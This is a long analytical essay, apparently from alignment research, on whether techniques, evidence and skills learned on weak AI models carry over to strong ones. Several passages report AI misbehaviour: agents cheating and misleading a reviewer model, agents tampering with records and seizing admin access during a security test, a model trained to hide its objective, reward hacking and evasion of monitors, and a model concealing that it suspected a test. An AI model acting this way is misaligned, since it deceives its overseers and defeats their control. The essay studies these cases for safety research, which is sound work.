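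Research taste is a researcher's judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. For example, the plan's author chose to have the model imitate good answers instead of comparing good answers with bad ones, because published attempts at comparison had sometimes backfired on small datasets. Judging whether a result is sound when someone else chose the experiment and wrote it up is a separate skill.

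### Know-how that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins documented an example in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser developed by a Canadian defence laboratory. None of them got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had built a working laser, and talking to a go-between who had not built one wasn't enough. In later work, Collins described one obstacle. A wire inside the laser had to be short, but at first nobody knew that its length mattered, so nobody mentioned it. People who copied the layout of a working laser made the wire short enough without knowing why it had to be.

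Machine learning has less of this problem, because a laboratory that releases its code and trained model gives others the working system itself. Written knowledge also helps. Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for ways to reduce sycophancy, with and without a survey of earlier papers. The agents' best method achieved 29% of the possible improvement with the survey and 21% without it. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference is only suggestive.

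Code seldom records what its authors tried and dropped, or which of their results they distrust, so someone who has only the code may be stuck when it fails on the next model. The details of human feedback that Cotra expected to matter are even harder to pass on in writing, because a laboratory can publish its instructions to raters but not the raters' training and experience.

### When experience produces good judgement

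Tacit knowledge can also be wrong, and the people who have it may be unable to tell. Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the cues experts notice to predict what will happen, and the experts must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions reasonably well, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, although they may feel just as confident.

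Kahneman and Klein also warned about misleading feedback. They retold the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself.

Alignment researchers get plenty of practice working on current models. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called the experimental part of the field "an unusually empowered empirical discipline". Researchers can observe and alter any part of a model, and their experiments run at the speed of a computer, whereas biologists wait for slower physical processes. Someone who writes down a prediction before each experiment could be corrected hundreds of times in a year.

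The feedback can still mislead. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents improve a model's resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model is processing. The agents saw their score on only one benchmark, and their best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement there. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it achieved 2% and −12%, the negative score meaning that it made the model worse. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Each raised its own score, but its best method produced almost no average change on tests the team had not seen. A person who learned from one of those scores would have become confident in methods that do not work on other tests.

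Patterns that hold across models are hard to establish because each generation differs from the last. An intuition about which data fixes sycophancy may fail when the model or its raters change. Experimental skill is mostly knowing how researchers fool themselves, such as by forgetting a control or believing a lucky result. Researchers will make the same mistakes with a strong model, so this skill has the best chance of lasting.

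With a strong model, the feedback may disappear. If nobody can tell whether a research plan is correct, or if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, people can work with it for years without learning how it really behaves. Their confidence will probably grow anyway, so experience could do harm, as in the invented case where the old team keeps looking for the small model's faults. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often expert in some of their tasks and not in others, and the same is likely to be true of alignment researchers. An experienced researcher may be excellent at spotting a badly designed test but no better than a newcomer at guessing a superintelligent system's goals.

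### The auditing game

One way to provide feedback is to hide a fault in a model and ask people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to get high scores from the reward models used in RLHF by exploiting their errors. They invented these errors, such as a tendency to rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and taught the model about them with documents they wrote. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors and to conceal its objective. It also exploited others that it had only read about.

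Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams provoked odd behaviour with unusual prompts, searched the training data, and examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into components that people can often label. The training data was decisive because it contained the documents about errors in reward models. Once a team had found those, it could connect the model's odd habits to a single aim.

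The game does not test skill transfer well because it did not compare experienced auditors with able beginners. The difference in results matched the difference in access, but with only one team in the restricted group, even the effect of access is uncertain. The game is more useful for training. Auditors commit to a view and then learn whether they were right, which rarely happens when they audit a model whose faults nobody knows.

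Human auditors who practice on planted faults may be learning to find only faults of that kind. Szablewski and colleagues have shown how much the success of interpretability tools can depend on the way researchers create a fault, and the same could be true of human auditors. A model that developed its own hidden objective would not come with documents describing that objective. Newer tools make auditors less dependent on such documents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In tests on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

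If a tool automates a step that auditors have practised, their experience matters only for what remains, such as deciding what to look for and whether to trust the tool's output. Researchers could measure how much that experience still helps by comparing experienced auditors with able newcomers, giving both groups the same new tool and model.

### Automated researchers against experienced ones

The same question applies to research taste. Anthropic's April 2026 study had agents work on one problem, weak-to-strong supervision. In August, Chen and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave similar agents ten alignment failures and compared the agents' methods with those of experienced people. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

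For each failure, the researchers chose an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on the failure for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and posted the results for the others to see. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data.

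The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 on a benchmark has made a quarter of the possible improvement. The researchers combined these shares across three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes the corresponding root. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.27 but a geometric mean of 0, so agents could not neglect any benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

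The agents' scores rose steadily on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied a leading method for each failure to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. In automated audits, these methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case at both sizes. This is good evidence that the techniques transfer across a small difference in model size, though all the models were small by current standards.

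The damage check was lenient. A method usually passed unless a capability score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

### The human baseline

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, and for two and a half years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, which a second expert then reviewed. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

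The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents, which could try something, see what went wrong and try again. The human researchers submitted a written plan and never saw a result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and passed the damage check. A researcher who had seen that result could have weakened the training and resubmitted, as the person who wrote the Gemma 2 plan had proposed to do in that case.

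The agents' score was also the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically shifted each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The highest of four human ideas would be only about 3 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledged both problems and did not treat the result as a direct comparison. They noted that researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

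### Starting from a human idea

A second experiment bears more directly on taste. Chen and colleagues ran 30 new searches in which an agent began with one of the human ideas, implemented it faithfully and then tried to improve it. In another 30, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

They then asked whether several human ideas would help a team more than one would. For jailbreaks, they compared teams of five agents that started with no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones, and ran each setup seven times. The teams without human ideas scored highest, but the differences were within the margin of error. Starting with five ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, after which all the teams settled on much the same approach.

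The human ideas may have added little because the agents already had something similar. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both work mainly by training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Both drew on published work. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. The experiment tests only whether a person needs to choose the starting point. As Chen and colleagues pointed out, it does not test whether human ideas help, because every agent had read the literature that humans wrote.

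For failures that already have good benchmarks, skill at choosing a starting point seems less valuable at present, because agents that try 150 methods in two days can recover from a poor start. This doesn't show that the skill fails to transfer, since an experienced researcher might still choose better starting points than a novice would. The study included no novices, so it cannot show whether experience on weak models makes people better at choosing them.

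The study does show that the agents' success still depended on people's experimental skill. People chose the failures, inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark, and made the agents improve on several benchmarks at once. The single-benchmark experiments show what happens without that last precaution.

The researchers also tried the method on a model slightly stronger than the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% in automated audits covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples. The result suggests that a weaker AI can do useful alignment work on its successor when the faults can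 be measured. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Judging what the agents produce

These agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark, so people would have to notice the failure first and then judge whether a proposed remedy works. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike hopes to build a model that is as good at alignment research as he and his colleagues are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Someone would have to decide when a model had reached that standard. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's early version of the plan from 2022, gave this as a reason for people to keep doing alignment research themselves, writing that being very good at it "increases the probability that we know what to look for".

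Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, such as biology, they have to interpret results, but new experiments can show that an interpretation is wrong, and experts have a good record of reaching agreement. He puts much of alignment research in this category, including the auditing game. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, nobody can run an experiment or check a proof before they need the answer, so people think about the question, argue, and often keep disagreeing. Conceptual alignment research includes identifying new threats, criticising proposals that nobody can test yet, and making the overall case that a system is safe.

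By this division, the August study mostly concerned measurable improvements. It provides little evidence about whether agents, or the people judging them, can handle conceptual work.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that experience with current models should help people judge empirical research, because experiments keep correcting them. There is much less reason to expect it to help with conceptual research, where such corrections are rare. But Carlsmith expects that building superintelligence safely will require a lot of conceptual work. He is more hopeful about the earlier step of building a trustworthy automated researcher at the level of top human experts, which he thinks may need mainly the kind of empirical research people already do.

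His proposed solution is to automate empirical research first and use it to improve how people judge everything else. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Such experiments would also give human judges some practice with feedback, which conceptual work lacks. It is uncertain how much that practice would help them judge a safety argument with no known answer.

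### Is judging easier than doing?

The plan for AI to do the research and people to judge the results assumes that judging is easier. Commenters on *A minimal viable product for alignment* disagreed about this. One imagined 2^200 proposals that would look promising to a reviewer, of which only 2^100 are correct. A proposal picked at random from these would almost certainly be wrong, and screening more strictly for proposals that look promising would not help. Another replied that the same count applies to proposals by human researchers, who still produce some good work. The count leaves out how an author arrives at a proposal and how good the reviewer is.

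They also argued about cryptography. One side thought it was clearly easier to recognise a good encryption system than to invent one. The other suggested that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, might have taken only about a tenth as much effort as learning to recognise a good system, for instance by discovering the attacks it had to resist. If alignment is similar, the ability to judge is valuable and slow to acquire, which is a reason to start learning it early. Today's researchers may not have it yet.

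Judging AI-produced work may differ from judging colleagues' work, because reviewers usually rely on an author's good faith. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably could not invent such a story, though a superintelligent suspect could. Similarly, a reviewer who reliably catches honest mistakes in code may miss a fault that the author has tried to hide.

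Chen and colleagues saw a mild version of this, confirming cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods. In most cases, the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer, another copy of Claude that read the agents' code, about a forbidden plan. One agent intended to defend training data that imitated a sycophancy test by calling it a generic pattern. None of the disguised plans produced a leading method, though the researchers noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

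Researchers also need skill in questioning honest models. Transformer described users who found glaring problems in Claude Opus 4.5's work that the model had not mentioned but identified at once when asked directly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research plausibly attributed this to training that penalises a model for pointing out flaws in its own work. Someone who has seen many failed experiments is more likely to ask the right question, and that ability should remain useful as long as models answer honestly.

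### A change of goal in interpretability

The recent history of interpretability gives some indication of which skills last, because large groups of specialists have changed their goals. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into meaningful parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at other levels of detail.

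One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought may miss more. Another reason was the need to investigate incidents such as Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, whose explanation can depend on what the model was thinking at the time.

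The original programme had also disappointed many people. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers hoped to map combinations of neurons to concepts with tools such as sparse autoencoders. They had early success on artificially simple models, but on real language models, different teams produced different maps of the same network. A component that seemed to stand for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

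Some of the underlying ideas survived in new tools. A sparse autoencoder compresses a network's activity into a small number of active components and tries to reconstruct the activity from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that does the same with ordinary language in place of the components. One model describes the activity in words, a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description, and training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic now runs monitors on its models that are based on tools that translate activity into text, although the interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

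Marks, who led the auditing game, and Lindsey both worked on the new tool as well. This is consistent with skill transfer, but a company would probably have kept its talented researchers even if their earlier experience didn't help with the new work.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier and was more explicit about what it kept. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that the team's "skills, tools and tastes" transferred well to important problems outside its old specialty. It also concedes that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters most today, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The report of transfer is weak evidence because the researchers were assessing their own skills and did not compare themselves with able people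 from other fields.

Their advice to others is more informative because it shows what they think they learned. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those fail. They also recommend checking each project against a measurable task, which "stops you fooling yourself". Neither piece of advice depends on how a particular network works.

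Beliefs about the networks themselves have not lasted as well. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in an early image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons when those concepts don't interfere with each other. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that much of the field, himself included, misread this evidence. He attributes the mixing in that network to flaws in its design, and says weak tools made it look worse. Later design improvements made at least 99% of the neurons in the network's last layer easy to interpret, without changing its size or training data.

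How far this extends to language models is still disputed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work was important but partly overstated. He warned that its striking figures for language models do not come from a like-for-like comparison. If Cammarata is right, specialists spent years trying to untangle networks largely because of what they had seen in a few unrepresentative ones. Cammarata reached his new view by spending months re-examining neurons in that early network and comparing them with neurons in newer models.

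## Can one claim hold while the others fail?

Interpretability researchers changed their goal recently, so nobody knows how much of what they kept will last. Research on adversarial examples and on RLHF has a longer record, and in both fields the techniques, the evidence and the skills have not held up equally well.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people saw no change, yet an image classifier, a network that names what a picture shows, got them wrong. Steinhardt cited such pictures, called adversarial examples, as a finding that generalises. Networks with a different design or different training photographs also got many of the altered pictures wrong, which suggested that the fault was not limited to one network.

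The observation was good evidence about later classifiers. Over the next decade, researchers redesigned image classifiers several times and made them far more accurate on ordinary pictures, but the classifiers remained vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The remedies did much worse. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted for 2018. People who search for adversarial examples usually follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences hid or scrambled the gradient, so the usual search found few adversarial examples. The inventors took this as success, but the examples still existed. Athalye and his colleagues adapted their search to each of the seven, and defeated six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini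 and two colleagues got past thirteen newer defences.

Most of these defences had never worked as claimed, even on the networks they were built for, so it would be misleading to say that they failed to scale. A method can seem to work on a weak model only because of a measurement error, and better testing can expose that error immediately, without a stronger model. Anyone who asks whether an alignment method will work on superintelligence should first ask how hard people have tried to break it on the models that already exist.

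Adversarial training held up better. In this method, developers produce adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. Athalye and his colleagues could not attack it much more successfully than its inventors had, but the trained network still mislabelled more than half of the altered pictures from a standard set of small photographs.

The skill of testing defences also lasted. By 2020 researchers had published the advice to adapt the test to the defence, and the inventors of the thirteen newer defences had tried to follow it. They were able researchers, but they missed weaknesses that the experienced testers found. The comparison is imperfect because inventors have a motive to stop testing early, and the testers chose which defences to examine. Still, it suggests that reading the advice was no substitute for practice. Language models have the same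 general weakness to hostile inputs, and in 2025 a group that included Carlini and Tramèr got past twelve recent defences for them.

### RLHF from robots to chatbots

For some tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, success is easy to recognise, but it is difficult to write a formula that rewards success and nothing else. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the formula with people's judgements. A person watched two one- to two-second clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, while the system learned to behave in ways that the reward model scored highly. People kept judging new clips as the behaviour improved.

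If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards for the two clips, each summed over the whole clip, the formula for the person's choice is

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If one clip's predicted reward is 1 higher than the other's, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 73%, and if it is 2 higher, the chance is 88%. Because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which limits the predicted chance to 95%.

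On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the system matched or beat ordinary training on some but never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

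Five years later, OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions and called the result InstructGPT. The 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

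From robots to language models, the general approach transferred more than the specific recipe, because OpenAI started from a model that had already learned from a vast body of text. There is better evidence that the technique itself transferred between language models, since OpenAI trained InstructGPT at three sizes, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. By either standard, RLHF transferred well beyond backflips. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, credits it with making the public release of chatbots possible, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

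Developers still use RLHF, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics and code. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes RLHF's early success in making models less offensive and a lasting side effect, sycophancy that can extend to indulging users' delusions.

It is harder to say whether the researchers' skill transferred. Christiano and Leike worked on both the 2017 experiments and InstructGPT, but this is as weak a sign of skill transfer as the continuity in Anthropic's interpretability team. The researchers learned lessons from the early experiments about the low-level details that Cotra later emphasised. On one robot task, human raters produced better results than a computer that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers attributed this to having told the raters to prefer a robot that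 was standing upright. They also found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Others could read these lessons in the paper, so knowing them doesn't prove that the people who ran the experiments had an advantage.

### A discouraging result that did not carry over

RLHF is also a technique that transferred when an observation about it did not. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's 2022 paper, reports that small models did worse on a wide variety of tests after RLHF. Researchers call such a loss of ability an alignment tax. After RLHF, models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters instead did better on tests without worked examples in the prompt, and as well as before on tests with a few.

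A team with only small models might have abandoned RLHF because it made the models perform worse. The team would have been right about its small models but wrong to expect the same of larger ones. Anthropic avoided this mistake by training models of several sizes and looking at how the performance loss changed. The case shows that a technique can succeed on a strong model even when weak models gave people reason to expect trouble, though a single wrong forecast doesn't show that the likelihood ratio was 1.

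### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a cautionary case, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators watched through a single camera, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

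As a technique, the white lines were useful for that robot and little else, because essays and research plans have no equivalent. But the observation applies to any system trained on people's approval. OpenAI noted at the time that the method was only as good as the evaluators' sense of what looks correct. The next year, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported further cases of reward hacking in systems that learned from human feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later theoretical paper on the problem, uses the robot hand as an example of how RLHF can favour behaviour that looks better than it is.

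The experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues in 2024 seemed to confirm the warning in language models. The rates below cover only cases where the model was wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a story, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
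| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these settings, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after RLHF, up from 42.9% before it and worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on part of this evidence. They had meant to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter as the answer to about 98% of questions. To find out why, they went through the original code and found that it cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to fewer than 500 before the model received them. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story,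 so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the setting with general chat preferences, but gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They therefore attributed most of the accuracy gain to the full stories.

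*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings, and it accepts that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. In a reply printed with it, the original researchers stood by their claim, arguing that real raters don't have time to check long documents either and that companies with less computing power often cut off long texts in training.

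The critique makes the percentages a poor guide to well-built training systems, but it also strengthens the resemblance to the robot hand. In the robot experiment, evaluators could not see depth, and in the language experiment, the reward model was not given the story. Both systems learned to appear successful without doing the task correctly, and both learned the real task much better once the researchers supplied the missing information. The robot hand is therefore good evidence that RLHF will reward appearances wherever the judge lacks the information to tell the difference. It does not show how often judges lack that information in ordinary training. With a strong model, the missing information may be something that no human has.

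### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, gave three public Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself. He and Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, published the lectures with an introduction by Wiblin. In Wiblin's summary, Christiano's evidence is that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

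Christiano's main example was an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents cheated to get a good mark on an OpenAI computer security test. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the agents tampered with records, attacked Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the test. Christiano argued that an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course. The agents did not, however, treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control.

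Other researchers have found support for his account of score-seeking. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), a team at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed graded tasks it could find. The resulting model cheated on many other graded tasks. When nobody mentioned grading, it behaved no worse than ordinary Claude and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the team could get it to drop such refusals by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. How dangerous this habit of cheating would be in a strong model depends partly on how much of its work resembles a graded task.

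Evidence on whether cheating is getting worse is mixed. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, 11% of the time, while Grok cheated 78% of the time. Mantas Mazeika, one of the test's creators, said that models learning to evade their monitors had been "mainly theoretical until recently". TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports lower rates on a different test, by the company Gray Swan: 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These low rates are good news, since a rise would have supported Christiano. They are weaker evidence against his point about subtler cheating, because a test counts only cheating it can detect.

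Christiano said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. He thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He did not expect them to do that, so he hoped the chance was much lower, but he considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He stressed that he had no quantitative model and that any such number is a subjective opinion.

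In September, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In a November interview, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he called the risk over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". That description is too rough to show how far his estimate had moved. The recent developments that he said had greatly changed his views concerned the speed of AI progress, including AI's results in mathematics and computer science. Much of his estimate depends on how soon much stronger systems arrive, so it is not a measure of how badly alignment techniques are failing.

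Christiano doubts that techniques will transfer to more powerful systems but is confident that evidence will. He told BetaKit that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". In the same conversation he used recent incidents, which had done little harm, as evidence that much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm. That argument works only if observations of current models are evidence about later ones.

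### Scoring the cases

None of these cases shows a technique transferring while skill fails to, but one is easy to construct. Suppose the team with the sycophantic model turns its recipe into a program that anyone can run. Two years later, newcomers run it on the large model, and its rate of agreeing with mistakes falls to 4%, both in subjects the raters know and in those they don't. The technique has transferred, and the team's early results were good evidence that it would. But the original team could not have done better than the newcomers, so its experience made no difference.

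| Case | Technique transfer | Evidence transfer | Skill transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Mostly no, since many defences never worked | Yes, the weakness persisted | Probably yes, for testing defences |
| RLHF from robots to chatbots | Yes, where people can judge the results | Yes, for the warning from the robot hand | Plausible, but without a fair comparison |
| Alignment tax in small models | Yes, RLHF worked on larger models | No, the loss of ability did not recur | Not tested |
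| Packaged recipe (invented) | Yes | Yes | No |

The entries apply to particular methods, observations and skills. A warning from RLHF research carried over, but a worry about lost ability from the same research did not, so a single score for "evidence from RLHF" would hide the difference.

### How the claims depend on one another

A technique may work on a strong model even if nobody had grounds to expect it to, but developers have to decide whether to rely on it before they know whether it works. They base that decision mainly on evidence from weaker models. If that evidence did not transfer, they would be guessing, even if the technique turned out to work.

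In November 2026, for example, Goodfire, Cammarata's company, unveiled a method that rewards a model for solving problems in the right way. It uses a probe, a small program that recognises a concept such as cheating in the model's internal activity. Booth reports that the method sharply reduced cheating in early tests, but only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones. Thomas Fel, one of Goodfire's researchers, expects larger models to represent such concepts more cleanly. If he is right, probes should become easier to build as models grow. Researchers can check this at intermediate sizes, and confirming it would give developers a better reason to trust the method than its success on small models alone.

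Failures can also provide evidence, especially when researchers understand them. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting human judgements only at the start of training. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on endlessly. The researchers found that the early clips did not cover the behaviour the player developed later, so the reward model had learned only part of what people wanted. The result concerned one game, but the explanation applies to any learned reward. It led them to conclude that people should keep giving feedback throughout training. The laws of overoptimisation later described a similar problem in language models.

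Research skill consists partly of remembered evidence. A researcher who knows about the *Pong* result will ask when a new project collected its ratings, and will be suspicious if it collected them at the beginning. This habit is useful only as long as reward models keep failing in the same way. Experimental craft depends less on the models. For example, Chandna and colleagues found the missing stories because an implausibly regular pattern of answers made them check the code.

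Skill also improves the evidence that later decisions rest on. The published results on seven defences looked like good evidence that they worked until Athalye and his colleagues tested them. Without people who can find such errors, a field may collect many observations and still be wrong about what they show. Automated research needs this skill too, because an AI agent can repeat one faulty measurement across hundreds of experiments.

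The claims also tend to succeed or fail together because all three are more likely to be true if weak and strong models learn in similar ways. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that they do, and gives each claim these invented probabilities:

| Claim | If the models learn alike | If they do not | Overall | After the technique fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technique works on the strong model | 60% | 10% | 35% | 0% |
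| Observations on the weak model are informative | 90% | 30% | 60% | 48% |
| Experience with the weak model helps | 80% | 50% | 65% | 59% |

If the technique fails, it is less likely that the models learn alike, which lowers the other two probabilities, though not close to zero. The chance that all three claims are false is 16%, even if nothing else connects them. Treating the claims as independent and multiplying their separate chances of failure gives only 9%. Someone who defends work on weak models by saying that at least one of its benefits will transfer should use the higher figure.

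The table applies only to failures that came as a surprise. A failure that research on weak models had predicted can instead increase confidence in evidence transfer. If such predictions come true 90% of the time when observations of weak models are informative and 50% of the time when they are not, a correct prediction raises the probability that the observations are informative from 60% to 73%. If RLHF breaks down because people can no longer check a model's work, that failure will have been predicted, since OpenAI described the problem in 2017 using a robot hand that, viewed through a single camera, only appeared to grasp an object.

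## Does having only one chance defeat all three claims?

A correct prediction of failure helps only people who can still act on it. Yudkowsky's best-known argument for pessimism is that a failure with sufficiently capable AI would leave nobody able to do so. He made it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of difficulties on MIRI's website. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

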